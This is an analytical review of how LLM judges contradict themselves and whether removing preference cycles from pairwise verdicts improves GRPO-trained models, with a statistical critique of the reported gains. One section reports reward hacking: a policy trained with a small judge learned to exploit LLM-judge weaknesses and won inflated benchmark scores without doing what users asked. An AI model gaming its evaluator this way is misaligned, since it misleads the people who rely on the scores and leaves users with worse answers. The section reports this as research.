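| Judge | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| People | 14.5% | 33.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |

Seven of the 13 models were more consistent than the people on the easier questions, but only three were on the harder ones. Feng and colleagues conclude that human labels are a doubtful gold standard.

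The comparison is unfair to the people, however, because a different annotator judged each order of a pair. A comparable test for AI judges would give each order to a different model.

Disagreement between people limits how accurate any judge can appear when human preferences are the answer key. If two people would choose differently, even a perfectly consistent judge must disagree with one of them. This may be one reason why the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested score so similarly on MT-Bench, where kappa ranges only from 0.376 to 0.511. On JudgeBench, where the correct answer doesn't depend on taste, it ranges from 0.271 to 0.875.

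## Whether fewer contradictions make a better-trained model

Contradictions could harm training even if they are weak evidence about a judge's accuracy, because every verdict feeds into the policy's rewards. Liu and colleagues tested this by deleting cycles from the verdicts before calculating the rewards. The resulting models scored slightly higher than models trained on win rates, but the gain could be due to chance, and most of it may come from how the rewards treat ties.

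### How cycle removal works

The method is called Deconflicted Graph Rewards in the first version of the paper and Topological Consensus Rewards in the later one. Both versions follow the same steps:

1. The policy writes a group of answers to a prompt, and the judge compares every pair.
2. A program draws the preference graph, leaving out ties.
3. If the graph contains cycles, the program deletes as few arrows as it can until none remain.
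4. Each answer's reward is its remaining wins minus its remaining losses.
5. GRPO standardises the rewards within the group and updates the policy as usual.

The third step is the difficult one. The first version tries every possible deletion for groups of up to ten answers and uses an approximation for larger groups. The later version always uses an approximation, which orders the answers by wins and losses and deletes arrows that contradict the order. When there are no ties, the smallest possible number of deletions is Slater's *i*.

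In the four-answer example from earlier, A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and all three beat D. Deleting any one of the three arrows in the loop is enough, so the program has no good reason to choose one over another. The table shows the effect of deleting C's win over A:

| Answer | Wins minus losses | Advantage | Reward after deletion | Advantage after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +0.58 | 2 | +1.07 |
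| B | 1 | +0.58 | 1 | +0.53 |
| C | 1 | +0.58 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −3 | −1.73 | −3 | −1.60 |

Before the deletion, A, B and C get equal rewards. Afterwards, training reinforces A the most and C not at all, but a different deletion would have put B or C first.

The effect is larger in a group of three that forms a single cycle. Every advantage is zero if the program keeps all the verdicts, but deleting one gives advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22, as large an update as the policy would get from a perfectly clear ranking.

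The rewards are consistent with each other without this repair. Each answer's reward is a single number, so the rewards always rank the answers, perhaps with ties, even when the verdicts contain cycles. Cycles only change how far apart the rewards are.

### The training runs

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with GRPO and Qwen3-8B with GSPO, a related method that also standardises rewards within each group. For training, they used Qwen3-32B as the judge and 1,000 Chinese and English prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They then tested the models on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 was the judge, and on WritingBench, a set of writing tasks, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet was.

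The first version of the paper reports these scores:

| Source of the reward | 14B, Arena-Hard | 14B, WritingBench | 8B, Arena-Hard | 8B, WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 49.0 | 7.95 | 49.0 | 7.66 |
| Separate score for each answer | 48.5 | 8.18 | 50.0 | 7.89 |
| One ranking of the whole group | 49.7 | 8.26 | 50.8 | 8.08 |
| Win rate | 51.4 | 8.40 | 51.8 | 8.37 |
| Elo ratings, as in chess | 51.8 | 8.39 | 51.1 | 8.20 |
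| Cycle removal | 52.7 | 8.42 | 52.3 | 8.32 |

Cycle removal had the best Arena-Hard score for both models, but win rate did slightly better on WritingBench for the 8B model. The table also shows that avoiding cycles isn't enough to make a reward useful. A judge that scores each answer separately, or ranks the whole group at once, can't produce a cycle, but both methods trained worse models than win rates from pairwise verdicts, which can contain cycles.

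These figures are peak scores, the best result at any point in two training runs. A peak is partly luck, and a method whose scores fluctuate more will tend to have a higher peak.

The choice of judge instructions may also have inflated the gap. According to the first version, the results in the table came from one short set of instructions. But the 14B model's Arena-Hard scores in the table for win rate, Elo and cycle removal equal each method's best score in a separate test of four other sets. When cycle removal and win rate used the same instructions in that test, the gap between them was 0.6 to 1.5 points.

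The later version is more careful, reporting the mean and standard deviation of five runs with different random seeds. Cycle removal scored 52.9 ± 1.1 on Arena-Hard, and win rate scored 51.6 ± 1.0. Liu and colleagues mention t-tests but report no p-values. If the runs are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 1.3-point difference is about −0.2 to 2.8, and the p-value is about 0.09. A study would need 11 or 12 runs per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

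The spread between runs was 1.1 with cycle removal and 1.0 with win rate, so these results don't support the claim that removing cycles makes training more stable, at least from one run to the next.

The later version is also inconsistent about the instructions. It says the main comparison used the detailed criteria, but its results for each set of instructions list 51.8 for those criteria and 52.9 for the instructions without criteria. If the win-rate score of 51.6 came from the detailed criteria, the gap under the same instructions would be only 0.2 points.

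### What separates the rewards

The later version also tests HodgeRank, which gives each answer a score so that the gaps between scores match the verdicts as closely as possible. A win counts as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1. HodgeRank deletes nothing, and the model trained with it scored 52.5 ± 1.0 on Arena-Hard.

Some algebra, which is not in the paper, shows why this comparison matters. HodgeRank chooses scores s that add up to zero and minimise this sum over all pairs, where Y is the verdict:

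sum of (s_i − s_j − Y_ij)²

At the minimum, the gaps between an answer's score and all the others must add up to its wins minus its losses. Because the scores sum to zero, those gaps also add up to G times the answer's own score. Therefore:

HodgeRank score = (wins − losses) / G

GRPO's standardisation cancels HodgeRank's division by G, so HodgeRank gives the same advantages as wins minus losses counted over all verdicts. Cycle removal also uses wins minus losses, so the two methods give identical advantages in every group without a cycle. Any real difference between the trained models must therefore come from the groups with cycles.

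That difference is 0.4 points, with a 95% interval of about −1.1 to 1.9. Reliably detecting an effect this small would take about 110 runs per method.

Win rate differs from HodgeRank only in how it treats ties. The win-rate baseline comes from Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, who developed it for training image generators. Their formula divides an answer's wins by G − 1, so a tie earns nothing, just like a loss. The relation between the two rewards is:

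wins − losses = 2 × wins + ties − (G − 1)

If there are no ties, wins minus losses is the number of wins doubled and shifted by a constant, and standardisation removes both changes. The two rewards can therefore differ only when there are ties.

In the sound-therapy example from the first section, answer 4 won twice and tied once, while answer 1 won twice and lost once. Under the Pref-GRPO formula, both have a win rate of two-thirds, so both get an advantage of +1. Scoring by wins minus losses instead gives answer 4 an advantage of +1.26 and answer 1 an advantage of +0.63.

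If the Alibaba team used that formula, the 1.3-point gain over win rate splits into 0.9 points from counting ties differently and 0.4 from removing cycles. Neither part is statistically significant. If the team instead gave half a point for a tie, win rate and HodgeRank would produce the same advantages in every group, and the 0.9-point gap between them would be due to chance.

### When deleting an arrow improves the reward

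Removing cycles should help if it brings the rewards closer to those a perfect judge would give. A simple example, again not from the paper, shows when this happens. Suppose four answers have a true order from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), with no ties, and the judge gets one of the six verdicts wrong. The table gives the correlation between the resulting rewards and a perfect judge's rewards, averaged where several deletions are equally good.

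| Wrong verdict | Cycle? | Every verdict kept | After cycle removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between neighbours | no | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Between answers two places apart | yes | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Between first and last | yes | 0.89 | 0.99 |

A mistake that creates a cycle harms a group's rewards about as much as one that doesn't. When all pairs are equally likely to be wrong, the average correlation is 0.81 in groups with a cycle and 0.80 in groups where the mistake leaves no cycle.

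Removing cycles doesn't help on average either. In the groups with a cycle, the correlation is 0.81 both before and after. In simple loops, the program usually deletes a correct verdict, which lowers the correlation and cancels the gain from cases where the judge has reversed the best and worst answers.

The method works better on larger groups because most wrong verdicts that cause a cycle belong to several cycles, which makes them easier to identify. For groups of eight with one wrong verdict that causes a cycle, the average correlation rises from 0.978 to 0.988. This fits the advice of Liu and colleagues to use groups of eight or more. The improvement is small because one wrong verdict among 28 lowers the correlation only slightly.

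The same calculation may explain why deleting random arrows produced a slightly better policy than reversing them. Random changes add noise to the reward, and reversals add more than deletions. This is a simpler explanation than that of Liu and colleagues, who take the result as a sign of what causes cycles. In a loop caused by one wrong verdict, the average correlation with a perfect judge's rewards is 0.77 with every verdict kept, 0.72 after a random deletion and 0.60 after a random reversal. The Arena-Hard scores fall in the same order, from 52.5 for HodgeRank to 51.6 for random deletion and 51.0 for random reversal, though gaps this small could be due to chance.

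If some cycles are real preferences, deleting them also discards valid verdicts. *Back to Blackwell* (2026) instead trains policies directly on preferences that contain cycles. Its method, PROSPER, trains the policy to do well against an adversarially chosen competitor and under adversarially chosen weights on the judge's criteria. The paper also reports that having the judge check each criterion separately reduces inconsistent preferences but doesn't eliminate them.

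### Whether the conflict rate predicts the result

A developer might hope to choose between judges by their conflict rates and skip the expensive training runs. The first version of the Alibaba paper tested four sets of judge instructions, with these Arena-Hard scores for the trained 14B model:

| Instructions | Conflict rate | Win rate | Elo | Cycle removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed criteria, prefer a clear winner | 6.7% | 51.0 | 51.2 | 51.6 |
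| No criteria, prefer a clear winner | 6.3% | 51.2 | 50.8 | 52.7 |
| Safety first, prefer a clear winner | 5.7% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 51.1 |
| Safety first, declare a tie when in doubt | 2.3% | 51.4 | 51.8 | 52.0 |

The correlation between the conflict rate and the model's score was −0.38 for win rate and −0.06 for cycle removal. In the later version, they were about −0.7 and −0.2. A negative correlation means models trained with judges that contradicted themselves more did worse. A value near zero for cycle removal would suggest the method protects the model from those conflicts.

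Four points can't establish either. With so few, a correlation must be stronger than 0.95 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and the p-value for −0.7 is 0.3. The estimate is also unstable, since it changed from −0.38 to −0.7 for the same four sets of instructions.

The judge's accuracy rises almost in step with its conflict rate across these instructions, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The first version still concludes that consistency matters more for training than accuracy alone. In its data, accuracy also has a weak negative correlation (−0.22) with the win-rate policy's score, but accurate verdicts surely don't harm training.

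In the last two rows, which use the same criteria, the more cautious judge trained a better model with every reward. Even with cycle removal, which deletes the cycles from both judges' comparisons, the gain was 0.9 points. If that gain is real, at least part of it must come from something other than fewer cycles. A likely cause is that the cautious judge declared ties where the decisive judge guessed, which kept unreliable verdicts out of the reward.

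If removing cycles improves training, the advantage should grow with group size, because larger groups are more likely to contain a cycle. If a judge reverses 2.3% of its verdicts at random, about 7% of groups of four contain a cycle, compared with 29% of groups of seven. Liu and colleagues trained policies with groups of four to seven and found an advantage at every group size, but they say only that the advantage varied, not whether it grew. Both methods did best with groups of six.

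The paper also compares three judges. In its first version, cycle removal beat win rate by 1.3 points on average, and the largest gap, 2.27 points, came with the smaller Qwen3-14B as the judge. This could mean the method helps most when the judge is weak, although a weak judge may also declare more ties. The policy in this test is the 14B model in one version of the paper and the 8B model in the other.

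### Better judges on paper, worse models after training

It is hard to tell whether fewer contradictions make a better-trained model, partly because even a judge's accuracy, which is easier to interpret than its conflict rate, can fail to predict what a model will learn from the judge's verdicts.

The clearest example is *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), by Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale. They used the large model gpt-oss-120b as the reference judge and trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores. They then trained policies with the small judges and had the reference judge score the results.

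Two of the small judges agreed with the reference judge almost equally well. A 14B model that gave scores without reasoning, but had a list of criteria from the reference judge, scored 89.7 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. An 8B model that reasoned before scoring reached 89.3.

Policies trained with the 14B judge learned to get high scores from that judge while their scores from the reference judge fell, a failure known as reward hacking. Policies trained with the 8B judge got high scores from both the 8B judge and the reference judge.

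A smaller experiment with pairwise verdicts and a win-rate reward had the same outcome, although here the reasoning judge was also more accurate (94.8% against 90.0%). Training with pairwise verdicts took about six times as long as training with separate scores.

The reference judge's high scores were misleading. Liu, Yu and colleagues read the answers of the policy trained with a 4B reasoning judge and found that it had learned to exploit weaknesses in LLM judges instead of doing what users asked. These exploits also worked on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 was the judge. The policy, a modified Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.6 on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2.

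The Alibaba team's scores come from the same benchmark and the same judge. Their policies improved by only a few points, so nothing in particular suggests this problem, but a higher Arena-Hard score doesn't prove that the answers are better.

A developer wouldn't necessarily notice the problem from the conflict rate either. If answers that use such a trick always beat answers that don't, those verdicts are consistent with a ranking.

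Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found a smaller mismatch in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. They trained two small models, with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, to answer medical and scientific questions. The judge checked each answer separately against a list of criteria, so its verdicts couldn't form cycles. They varied how the judge reported its verdicts and measured its accuracy, its agreement with itself on reruns and the number of tied rewards.

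In one experiment, the judge either marked each criterion true or false or gave it a score from 0 to 10. Training on scores produced a better model in 10 of 16 comparisons, and in 7 of 8 with the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B. Yet that judge was less accurate with scores than with true-or-false verdicts in every setting.

The researchers' explanation is that finer scores produce fewer tied rewards, so the policy can learn from more groups. Scores reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight settings.

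The evidence for this is modest. Ten wins out of 16 could easily be chance. Seven out of eight is more suggestive, but each trained model counts twice, once for each of two test sets.

Another comparison, in which the judge gave its verdict without any explanation, suggests that ties matter less than this. For the 1.7B model on medical questions, with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, dropping the explanation raised the share of tied pairs from 34.8% to 69.4%, and in 38.8% of groups every reward was the same. The trained model still did just as well on both medical test sets (0.262 against 0.261, and 0.323 against 0.321).

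The results for consistency are also mixed. Scores from 0 to 10 had higher agreement on reruns than true-or-false verdicts in seven of eight settings. Part of that difference comes from the measure of agreement, which counts a change of one point as 90% agreement and a change from true to false as zero.

The researchers compared three formats that handled the judge's explanations differently. Verdicts without an explanation were the most repeatable, but training on them produced the best model in only 3 of 16 settings. Verdicts followed by an explanation produced the best model in 12, including ties for first place.

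### An earlier result on consistency

The idea that inconsistent rewards harm training is older than the conflict rate. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF*, studied reward models, which are trained on human preferences to score answers. They defined consistency as the ability to match each of two similar prompts with its right answer. One prompt might ask for the primary colours in subtractive colour models and the other for those in additive models. For the first prompt, a consistent reward model should score "cyan, magenta, and yellow" higher than "red, green, and blue".

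People chose the right answer about 83% of the time, while a standard 7B reward model scored 53.6%, barely better than guessing. Extra training on pairs of similar prompts raised the model's score to 64.2%. Its accuracy on ordinary comparisons rose only from 75.6% to 76.6%.

The researchers then trained one chatbot with the standard reward model and another with the more consistent one:

| Measure | Standard reward model | More consistent reward model |
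|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, first turn (out of 10) | 3.44 | 3.89 |
| MT-Bench, several turns (out of 10) | 2.39 | 3.18 |
| Usefulness, rated by people | 50.9% | 57.8% |
| Relevance, rated by people | 92.4% | 92.2% |
| Factual accuracy, rated by people | 49.1% | 50.0% |

This is better evidence of an effect on training than the Alibaba results, because people rated the answers and the gain in usefulness was statistically significant. But it compares only two trained chatbots, so some of the gain could come from differences between training runs.

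It also concerns a different kind of consistency, since single scores can't form a cycle. Shen and colleagues' test has a correct answer for every item, so it measures accuracy on unusually hard comparisons. The result suggests that better accuracy on hard cases can improve a policy even when average accuracy barely changes, but it doesn't show that removing contradictions would do the same.

### The missing experiment

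None of these studies varies the number of cycles while keeping the judge's accuracy and ties the same. Researchers could do this with a simulated judge. They could start with a trusted ranking of each group of answers, such as one from a strong reference judge, and then introduce a fixed set of mistakes in different arrangements.

For example, a judge might compare every pair of answers in two groups of four, each with a true order from 1 (best) to 4, and make two mistakes: preferring answer 2 to answer 1, and answer 3 to answer 1. If both mistakes are in the same group, the verdicts there fit the ranking 2, 3, 1, 4, and neither group contains a cycle. If the mistakes are in different groups, the group where 3 beats 1 contains a cycle, because 1 still beats 2 and 2 still beats 3. Both arrangements have the same accuracy, the same kinds of mistakes and no ties, but only the second contains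 a cycle.

The arrangement with the cycle should give slightly better rewards. The average correlation with a perfect judge's rewards is 0.79 when the mistakes are spread out and 0.70 when they are in the same group. If the trained policies followed the same pattern, a lower conflict rate at equal accuracy would be a bad sign, because the judge's mistakes would be concentrated in groups where they reinforce each other.

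The experiment should include a third set of policies trained on the spread-out mistakes after cycle removal. If the scores varied as much between runs as they did for the Alibaba team, detecting a one-point difference would take about 17 runs per set. People should rate at least some of the answers, since a policy can learn to exploit an LLM judge.

An easier first step would be to repeat the Alibaba comparison, counting each tie as half a point in the win-rate reward. In every group without a cycle, the advantages would then match those computed from wins minus losses, so any remaining gain from removing cycles would have to come from the cycles themselves.
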